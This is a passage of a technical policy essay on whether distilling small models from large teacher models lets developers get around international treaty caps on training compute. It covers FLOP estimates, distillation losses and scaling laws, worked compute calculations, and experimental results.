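# Distillation from large teacher models as a route around training-compute limits

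## Training-compute limits and what distillation is

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly do it for commercial reasons, since a small model costs far less to run than a large one and distillation from a large model often makes it perform better than it otherwise would. Distillation also matters for arms control because most proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI limit the computation a developer may use to train a model, and part of a student's ability can come from computation that someone used earlier to train the teacher.

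Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of numbers neural networks use. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP used to train one model. Miotti (2023) made such a cap the main provision of a treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a longer draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft), which would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

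### Why the drafts cap computation

Scher and colleagues concede that they would rather limit what a model can do than limit the compute used to train it. They limit compute because nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it. Testing the model after training is too late for their purpose, because once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

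Training compute can be calculated before training begins, because a developer has to decide the model's size and the amount of training data in advance, and those two numbers determine the FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can check the figure, because a company that rents out computing capacity can confirm how much a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. This matters a great deal for a treaty, since large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count.

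The remaining requirement is that FLOP be related to ability. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured the loss of language models, which is how badly they predict text they have not seen. With the best model size for each compute budget, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a trend that held over eight orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, though only loosely. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. A treaty that forbids everything above a compute threshold relies on this proxy much more heavily than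 a first filter does.

They also rate training compute as hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker model. This claim applies only when the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. Distillation breaks that condition because the student gets a different and richer training signal than it would from raw text. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list distillation among four techniques that could let developers stay under a threshold while keeping the abilities it was meant to catch. The three jurisdictions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to detect whether a developer used distillation to get around the limit.

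### Counting the FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about two FLOP per parameter per token. Training costs three times as much, as the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains. The forward pass, which yields the prediction, takes the usual two. Then a backward pass works out how to change the parameters, and it involves two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass: how the error depends on each parameter, and how it depends on the intermediate values inside the network. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, this gives

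$$C_{\text{run}} \approx 2ND, \qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND.$$

Many large models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for those $N$ means the active parameters.

The rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. This part is small as long as the network's width (the count of numbers it uses to represent each token) exceeds about a twelfth of that length in tokens, but with very long texts the rule underestimates the compute needed. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives correction terms for small models, where the vocabulary accounts for a larger share of the compute. The rule is still used, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), which estimates training compute with the factor of six.

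The European Commission (2025) also accepts $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. In one of its worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens requires about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they actually reach. The Commission allows a 30 percent error with either method, partly because some developers have to make the estimate before training is complete.

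### Logits, temperature and the distillation loss

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called the softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. For example, a model continuing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" might assign logits of 5, 3 and 1 to Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. If these are the only options, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. At temperature 4 they are 50.6, 30.7 and 18.6 percent. The order is the same, but the two wrong answers now have high enough probabilities for a student to learn from them.

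Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its modern form and its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credit Rich Caruana and collaborators with showing earlier that a single small model could learn what a whole collection of models had learned. They started from the observation that a trained model's wrong answers are informative. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so many times more often than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot. That ratio reflects what the classifier has learned about how things resemble one another, which the label "BMW" alone does not convey.

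Their test on handwritten digits was small by present standards. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, at temperature 20, it made 74. They then repeated this training without any pictures of a 3. After they corrected a single number, the smaller network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test set. It had learned about threes from the large network's probabilities on other digits.

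For a language model the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts. Write $c$ for the text so far, $y$ for the token that actually comes next, $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, with a superscript $\tau$ where the softmax uses a raised temperature:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid c) \;+\; \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_{i} q^{\tau}(i \mid c)\,\log\frac{q^{\tau}(i \mid c)}{p^{\tau}(i \mid c)}.$$

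The first term is the ordinary prediction loss used when training without a teacher. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and grows as their predictions differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher's predictions influence training. Hinton and colleagues got their best results when the ordinary term had a considerably lower weight than the teacher term. Raising the temperature reduces the second term's influence on the parameters by a factor of about $\tau^2$, and multiplying by $\tau^2$ restores it.

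In the Canberra example, suppose the teacher has the probabilities given above at temperature 1, and the student puts 60 percent on Canberra, 30 on Sydney and 10 on Melbourne. The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, which depends only on the 60 percent. The divergence from the teacher is 0.18, and to reduce it the student must also learn that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Melbourne. The student gets this kind of correction at every token of the training text, over a vocabulary of many thousands of entries in real models.

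In this method, called logit distillation, the teacher has to process all of the training text but does not need to have written it, so the text can be ordinary web pages. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) states that any such token-by-token matching requires the teacher's full distribution over next tokens and a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) that both models share. Providers of the strongest commercial models usually offer neither. So in practice, logit distillation is for people who have the teacher's weights (its trained parameters) or a provider that grants unusually broad access.

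### When the teacher gives only text, or only scores

Output distillation needs only the text that the teacher produces. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them token by token, using only the ordinary prediction loss. The answers may include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces output distillation to a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush. Anyone who can use the teacher through a chat window or a paid programming interface can do it.

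Text gives the student less information than probabilities do, because it shows only the token the teacher chose and not how likely the alternatives were. It also mixes features of the teacher's output that a developer might prefer to separate. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* distinguishes the teacher's decisions, which are worth copying, from its phrasing and tone, which take effort for a small student to learn and are of little use to it.

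Both methods share the weakness that the student always continues someone else's text during training but continues its own in use. One bad step early in a piece of arithmetic puts it in a position that its training never covered, and the next step is likely to be worse. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning theory that, in the worst case, the harm from small errors grows with the square of the task's length, so an answer twice as long can go wrong four times as badly.

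On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write. The teacher then goes over the student's text and gives its own probabilities at each position, including the positions that come after a mistake. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right],$$

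where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the student itself has produced, and $D$ is a divergence of the developer's choosing. The choice has some effect. The KL divergence in the form used above pushes the student to cover everything the teacher considers possible, which a much smaller model may be unable to do. With the two distributions swapped (the reverse KL), the student can concentrate on a few answers that the teacher rates highly, at some cost in variety. The method also presupposes a student that can already write passable answers, so it belongs to post-training, the later stages of training after the first large one on broad data.

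The lightest version uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student picked, and the loss at that token is $\log p - \log q$. This is the most common implementation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). If the student above writes "Sydney", to which it gave 30 percent and the teacher 11.7 percent, the loss is 0.94 and training makes "Sydney" less likely. Song and Zheng point out that the student can't learn from a single score what it should have written instead. Training also does little to directly raise the probability of a good alternative that the student rates as very unlikely.

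| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | Anyone | Probabilities for every possible next token | Weights, or a service that returns full probabilities |
| Output distillation | The teacher | Text | Text alone |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A score for each token of the student's text | Weights, or a service that scores text sent to it |

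The restriction in the last row is less of a barrier than it looks. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a student on feedback about its own outputs when the teacher returns only text. It trains another model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's and uses that model's output as the training signal. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works under the same restriction. Withholding a model's probabilities therefore makes distillation cruder but doesn't rule out any broad family of methods.

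### A worked example

Suppose a teacher has 400 billion active parameters and was trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP, which by the rule of six corresponds to about 42 trillion training tokens. A developer under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP wants a student with 30 billion parameters and has 5 trillion tokens of text to train it on. In the first case, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on all of that text. In the second, the developer fine-tunes the finished student (trains it a little further) on 10 billion tokens written by the teacher.

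| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | given | $10^{26}$ |
| Training the student on 5 trillion tokens | $6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{12})$ | $9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Computing the teacher's probabilities for those tokens | $2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{12})$ | $4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Generating 10 billion tokens with the teacher | $2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{10}$ | $8 \times 10^{21}$ |
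| Fine-tuning the student on them | $6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ |

Training the student takes just under the cap, less than one percent of the compute used to train the teacher. In the first case, running the teacher over the text takes more than four times as much compute as training the student on it, because the teacher is so much bigger. The two together come to $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly five times the cap. The developer has broken the rule only if it counts the FLOP used to run the teacher (its inference compute), and existing texts differ on whether to count them.

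In the second case, the student does its initial training on ordinary text with no teacher involved, and the whole project, including generating the teacher's text, takes about $9.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is legal even under a rule that counts every operation the teacher performs for the student. The project would exceed the limit only if the rule also counted the teacher's own training. On-policy distillation over the same number of tokens would take slightly more compute, because the student has to generate the text ($6 \times 10^{20}$ operations) before the teacher scores it, but it would also be legal.

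A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its own examples, would train the student in three weeks. Computing the teacher's probabilities would take them another three months, and training the teacher from scratch would take more than six years. The teacher has to be trained only once, however many developers distil from it. A developer who stores the teacher's probabilities can also train a second student of the same size for $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with no further teacher computation.

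### Where the teacher comes from

A cap on new training runs affects the teacher in the example quite differently depending on when and where it was trained and who trained it.

The teacher may predate the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, and the MIRI draft's commentary accepts that no treaty can stop people from using them. Distilling from such a teacher breaks no rule, because the teacher was lawful when its developer trained it and the student's run is under the limit. Anyone with enough chips to run a downloaded teacher can also use every method in the table above, including those that need its full probabilities.

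Or a party to the treaty may have secretly trained the teacher above the cap. Training the teacher is then the violation, and distillation lets the party profit from it in public. The owner can show inspectors a 30-billion-parameter model with a correct compute record and never mention where its training data came from. How plausible this is depends on how well inspectors can find hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concludes that finding undeclared facilities is the first task to become unmanageable as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably pick out sites of roughly 10,000 H100s or more and may miss smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s running at half of peak speed could train the teacher in the example in just under eight months. A smaller site would need longer, and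 inspectors would have other chances to notice it (sales records, power bills, employees who talk), so a hidden teacher of this size looks possible but difficult. Chips for such a site do exist, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's frontier AI chips have no publicly known owner.

Finally, the teacher may run in another country. The hardest case is a country that never joined the treaty, where training and running the teacher may both be legal and inspectors cannot visit the chips. The student's developer receives data, and the amount varies enormously between methods. Full probabilities for 5 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per entry, would fill about a million terabytes. To distil this way across a border, a developer would have to keep only the top few probabilities at each position or obtain the teacher's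 weights. The 10 billion tokens of text in the second case take up roughly 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

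## What scaling laws predict about a student's ability

How far distillation weakens a compute cap depends on how much a teacher improves a student whose own training stays the same. Dan Busbridge and colleagues, nearly all at Apple, measured this for logit distillation in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained hundreds of students under different teachers and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the quality of its teacher.

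### The fitted formula

Busbridge and colleagues varied students and teachers separately, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Six teachers each taught students of many sizes at several fixed compute budgets. Then four students, each with a fixed amount of data, learned from teachers that differed in size and length of training. All the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, with no weight on the ordinary prediction loss.

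For comparison, they fitted a law to 73 models that had no teacher:

$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The constant $E$, fitted at 1.22, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, since text is partly unpredictable. The terms with $A$ and $B$ are the loss added by finite model size and finite data. The other fitted values are $A = 3355$, $B = 18186$, $\alpha = 0.408$, $\beta = 0.431$ and $\gamma = 0.452$.

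The law for students rests on 697 distillation runs:

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\left(1 + \rho^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}, \qquad \rho = \frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}.$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's. Everything added to $L_T$ is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's. The last bracket has the same form as in the ordinary law and shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more text. The middle bracket depends on $\rho$, which compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the student would have reached on the same data with no teacher. This bracket is close to zero when the teacher is weak by that standard, so the student can match it almost exactly, and approaches one when the teacher is strong, so the student falls further behind. The fitted values are $c_0 = 2.549$, $c_1 =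 522.6$, $f_1 = 0.090$, $d_1 = 1.315$, $A' = 2243$, $B' = 24181$, $\alpha' = 0.321$, $\beta' = 0.637$ and $\gamma' = 0.764$.

Both laws predict losses to within about 1 percent, even for models stronger than those used in the fit. The second formula depends on the teacher's size and training data only through the teacher's loss, $L_T$. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large teacher trained briefly should therefore teach equally well if their losses are equal.

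The law has limits that matter for a treaty. It predicts loss on web text, and most of the models scored near chance on school mathematics and a broad multiple-choice exam, so it doesn't directly predict what a student will be able to do. Busbridge and colleagues also didn't test output distillation. They expect their broader findings to apply to it but say they can't be sure.

### When a teacher saves compute

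Whether distillation is efficient depends on which compute the developer has to pay for. Busbridge and colleagues calculated the best possible student for a given compute budget under four ways of counting compute, and compared it with a model of the same size trained without distillation on the same budget.

| Compute that counts toward the total | Which gives the better model |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | Distillation, up to a threshold |
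| Student's training and teacher's inference | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Student's training and teacher's training | Ordinary training |
| All three | Ordinary training |

The threshold exists because a model of a given size can only reduce its loss so far, with or without a teacher. A good teacher helps it reach that limit sooner. Larger models need more data to approach their limit, so the threshold rises with the size of the student. Beyond the threshold, ordinary training works at least as well as distillation, and better if the teacher is not ideal for that student.

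If a developer has to train a teacher just for one student, ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation at any realistic budget. The result changes when the teacher already exists, or when it will also teach other students or serve customers.

Busbridge and colleagues also estimate the savings at two chosen levels of quality. Distillation needs about half the compute of ordinary training for a student of 10 billion parameters, and about three quarters for one of 500 million. They present these figures as including all three kinds of compute, but that contradicts the rest of their analysis. The figures presumably leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

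A treaty that caps new training runs but lets old teachers keep running puts every developer in the first row of the table and keeps them there. Without a treaty, a developer with enough chips can train past the threshold and stop needing a teacher. Under a cap, a developer with a large enough student can't reach the threshold, so the teacher stays useful.

In the worked example, the formula gives a rough estimate that the 30-billion-parameter student would reach a loss of 1.744 on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary training, and 1.726 with the 400-billion-parameter teacher. Without a teacher, it would need about 11.4 trillion tokens to reach 1.726, or $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a little over twice the cap. A developer willing to accept higher running costs could spend the same $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on an 87-billion-parameter student and 1.7 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then 1.67 with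 the teacher and 1.72 without, and matching the teacher's effect through ordinary training would take a bit less than three times the compute.

These numbers extrapolate the law far beyond the models it was fitted to, and the gap between 1.744 and 1.726 is no larger than the law's usual error. Still, they roughly agree with a later estimate based on quite different evidence. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares released models on benchmarks. It tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably less than tenfold, and can reduce it much more for narrow ones.

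If the teacher's inference is counted, the best teacher becomes one only slightly bigger than the student but trained for very long, because running a large teacher over trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute. Such teachers are increasingly common. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an essay written during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds that models have been shrinking relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. Developers do this to reduce the compute needed to run the models, which also reduces the compute needed to distill from them.

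A developer who stores the teacher's probabilities for reuse doesn't need to keep all of them. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student did almost as well, within 0.01 in loss, when they kept probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and gave the ordinary prediction loss a weight of 30 percent. For the 5 trillion tokens in the example, that would take roughly 3,000 terabytes instead of a million. A data centre can hold that much, though it is still a lot to move across a border.

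### Barnett's forecast for reused models

An earlier analysis reached the conclusion that old models would add little to new ones. In Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), Matthew Barnett modelled a series of yearly training runs in which each new model learns from the last. Write $C_n$ for the compute actually used in year $n$, and $A_n$ for the compute that would have given the same performance from scratch. Then

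$$A_n = C_n + \alpha A_{n-1}, \qquad C_n = r\,C_{n-1},$$

where $r$ is the yearly growth in compute and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old model's value that survives the transfer. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the exponent in the scaling law.) After many years the ratio $A_n / C_n$ settles at $r/(r-\alpha)$.

If transfer is perfect and compute grows 4.2 times a year, as it did then, the ratio is only 1.3. Last year's model used so little compute compared with this year's that inheriting all of its training adds little. If compute grew only as fast as hardware improved, at 1.3 times a year, the ratio would be 4.1. Better algorithms would lower the ratio again, because they also make old training worth less. Barnett forecast that reuse would raise the abilities of the largest models only modestly.

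This has held up reasonably well at the frontier. Epoch AI argued in 2026 that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps companies with less compute catch up, and doesn't help them overtake. But Barnett's result depends on rapid growth, which a treaty would end. With $r = 1$ the ratio becomes $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 if nine tenths of the value survives. The effect is larger still if the teacher is an old model trained with more compute than the cap allows. In the worked example, the teacher's $10^{26}$ FLOP is over a hundred times the student's own compute, so even if only a tenth of it transferred, the student would match a model trained with twelve times the student's compute.

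The distillation law implies a much smaller share. The student gained the equivalent of about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP from a teacher that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, or roughly 1 percent. Barnett treated $\alpha$ as a constant but warned that it might depend on the scale of the models, and it seems to depend heavily on scale. A student with limited size and data can gain only so much, however good the teacher is.

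### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

Researchers call this limit the capacity gap. A better teacher makes a better student up to a point, beyond which a still better teacher makes the student worse. The fitted formula predicts this reversal for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues also trained a student of this size on that many tokens. The first three teachers below were trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

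| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.48 |
| 546 million parameters | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 1.82 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| 7.75 billion parameters | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 12.6 billion parameters, 512 billion tokens | 1.89 | 2.48 |

The differences are small next to the law's error, but Busbridge and colleagues saw the same turn in the losses they measured. They also give a simple mathematical case in which it must occur. Suppose the target is a sum of many components. The teacher can represent the first $m$ of them and the student the first $n$, and each model has a fixed limit on the total size of its coefficients. While $m$ is smaller than $n$, a bigger teacher gives a better student. Once $m$ passes $n$, the teacher has to shrink its coefficients on the shared components to stay within its limit while representing others that the student can't,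 and the student copies the shrunken values.

Training a teacher on more data can cause the same problem as making it larger. In a toy experiment with small networks, a teacher of fixed size became less effective once it had been trained on enough data. A student with a larger training budget can also use a stronger teacher, so Song and Zheng describe the capacity gap as depending on learning resources as well as parameter counts.

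Later experiments found the gap in other settings. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3 percent, while one trained on 300 billion tokens raised them by only 2.8 percent. A teacher the same size as the student, also trained on 300 billion tokens, raised them by 4.3 percent. In *KDFP*, an October 2026 study of distillation methods, replacing a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher with a 6.9-billion-parameter one mostly did not help.

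Lu and Liu also qualify the claim that a teacher's loss is all that matters. The loss predicted the student's improvement well on text like the training data. On unfamiliar text and on benchmarks, however, some smaller teachers with a higher loss improved the student more than larger ones with a lower loss. An inspector therefore couldn't identify which old models would make dangerous teachers simply by ranking them by loss or training compute.

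The capacity gap is reassuring for a treaty. In the worked example, the best teacher for the 30-billion-parameter student would have a loss of about 1.58. The formula gives the 400-billion-parameter teacher a loss of 1.55, so it is already slightly stronger than ideal. A far stronger teacher, with a loss of 1.40, would produce a student with a loss of 1.742, hardly better than with no teacher at all. By this calculation, a cap on the student's training limits what it could gain even from a secret teacher much larger than any that exists.

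Developers can work around the gap by using an earlier checkpoint of the teacher (a copy saved partway through its training), or by first teaching a medium-sized model that then teaches the small one. These methods let the owner of a very strong model make use of it, but the student's own size and data still limit its ability.

### Students that surpass their teachers

A student can also outperform its teacher. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, this happened when the student was larger than the teacher and had a moderate amount of data. With more data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, because a large student that sees enough of a weak teacher's predictions learns to reproduce its mistakes too. The fitted formula can't describe these cases because all its terms are positive, so it always puts the student's loss above the teacher's.

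On-policy distillation shows the effect more strongly. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, took models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained each on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones. They used these trained models as teachers for untrained models of every size. Their law for the student's best score $G_S$ is

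$$1 - G_S = 0.97\, N_S^{-0.30}\, N_T^{0.27}\,(1 - G_T)^{0.95},$$

where $G_T$ is the teacher's score, both scores are fractions of problems solved, and sizes are in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, $N_T$ takes the student's size, since extra teacher size had stopped helping by then. A student of 0.5 billion parameters in fact did worse under bigger teachers, with a best score of 40.8 percent under a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7 percent under a 14-billion one.

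The positive exponent on $N_T$ means that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one produces a better student. Bao and colleagues checked this with a 7-billion-parameter student. The student scored 73.8 percent after distillation from a 3-billion-parameter teacher that had done only a tenth of its reinforcement learning and scored 66.0 percent. It scored 77.5 percent after distillation from a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6 percent.

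Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score exceeded the teacher's. In the most extreme case, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7 percent with a teacher that scored only 39.8 percent. But that student could already solve around 70 percent of the problems before distillation, and reinforcement learning on the student itself worked better than any weak teacher. The student's advantage over its teacher came from its own size and earlier training, both of which a cap on training compute restricts.

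### Whether a cap on new teachers fixes the ceiling

Defenders of compute caps can therefore argue that distillation only spreads existing ability. On this view, small developers can catch up, but nobody can surpass the best existing teacher, so a ban on stronger teachers would limit every developer's models. The scaling law supports much of this argument, since it predicts that students stay behind their teachers and that each model has a lowest possible loss that depends on its size. Epoch AI adds that it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability.

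Even if the argument is right, the ceiling on a student's ability is higher than the cap on training compute suggests. The teacher in the worked example was trained with a hundred times the legal limit, and if a treaty were signed later, stronger teachers would already exist. The ceiling also doesn't limit how many developers can reach it, and for some dangers the number of developers with a given ability may matter as much as the highest ability anyone has. No single teacher sets the ceiling, because a student that learns programming from one model and chemistry from another can have a wider range of abilities than either.

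The more serious objection is that a model's ability is not fixed. Most current models do better when they produce a long reasoning trace before answering, so the same model is a stronger teacher when it has more time. The philosopher Toby Ord based two arguments against training-compute thresholds on this effect, and Ruiloba Portilla tested them against public benchmark data.

Ord's simpler argument is that developers can replace training compute with inference compute, running a small legal model for longer until it performs like a large illegal one. The data show that running a model for longer raises its scores but doesn't fully make up for less training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with $10^{25}$ reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many tokens for a tenth of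 the training compute. (Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but these two token counts differ by about 1.2.) Beyond some number of tokens the scores stopped rising, and at any given number the models with more training scored higher.

### The amplify-and-distil loop

Ord also argues that the gain can be made permanent. In the amplification step, a model spends a lot of inference compute on each problem, through long reasoning or many attempts, and produces better answers than it could give quickly. In the distillation step, a second model of similar size learns from those answers until it can give them quickly. The second model then spends a lot of inference compute itself, starting from a higher level, and produces still better answers for a third model to learn from. If each round brings some improvement, the ceiling rises without anyone training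 a large teacher.

A loop of this kind has worked in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero searched through many possible continuations before each move, and its neural network learned to predict the moves that the search chose. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so errors didn't build up unnoticed. Mathematics and programming are similar, though not quite as clear-cut, because a computer can check many answers. In fields with no reliable check, a model that learns from its own long reasoning may reinforce its own mistakes.

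A compute cap would barely slow a loop in which each model trains the next on its own best answers. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter student makes 16 attempts at every problem and keeps the best, until it has 10 billion tokens of good answers. Generating all the attempts takes $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and training the next model on the good answers takes $1.8 \times 10^{21}$. The student in the example has $10^{23}$ FLOP left under its cap, enough for eight such rounds, or for more than fifty if the cap doesn't count inference.

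It is much less certain that the rounds would keep producing gains. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions are in place. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary widely, and newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off. Both trends make good reasoning traces much cheaper to produce. But public data don't show whether any company is running the loop, so this is evidence that developers could afford it, not that it works.

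The distillation step, at least, seems to lose little of the gain from one round of reinforcement learning. When Bao and colleagues used a model trained by reinforcement learning to teach an untrained copy of the same size, the copy came within half a percentage point of the reinforcement learning result at all five model sizes.

They also tried distillation in chains, where a model of 0.5 billion parameters taught one of 1.5 billion, which taught one of 3 billion, and so on up to 14 billion. The chain ended at 76.8 percent, slightly below the 77.7 percent that the largest student reached when it learned directly from the smallest teacher. So repeating the distillation step brings no gain by itself and slightly lowers the score. This doesn't refute the loop, because no model in the chain reasoned for longer or trained further before it taught the next. But any lasting gain has to come from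 the amplification step, which neither study measured over several rounds.

A model's size also limits what it can learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size fail to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. A loop that never increases the model's size should eventually reach this limit, but nobody knows how capable a model with 30 or 90 billion parameters could become with ideal training data.

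Whether a cap can restrain the amplification step depends on how much trial and error that step needs. Epoch AI points out that building reasoning ability across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, and distillation alone is rarely enough. If that remains true, a developer who runs the loop will use a lot of compute on attempts, and a treaty that counts those attempts as training can limit the loop. If each round needs only a few billion tokens of well-chosen answers, the loop will fit under almost any cap that still allows useful models.

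## Experiments with students trained on a teacher's probabilities

By the fitted scaling law, a good teacher is worth between two and three times a student's own training compute at the sizes in the worked example. The direct way to test a claim like this is to train the same small model twice on the same text, once to predict the next token and once to match a teacher's probabilities. Most researchers who do this hold the number of tokens equal, which leaves the teacher's inference out of the comparison. For a teacher with $N_T$ parameters and a student with $N_S$, both processing $D$ tokens, the omitted compute relative to the student's own training is

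$$\frac{2N_T D}{6N_S D} = \frac{N_T}{3N_S}.$$

A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute of the run.

### Students that start from random weights

In the best-known comparison, from *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Its average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it. The team also trained smaller models and measured their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The same teacher reduced perplexity from 23 to 21 at 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 at 400 million and from 17 to 15 at 1 billion.

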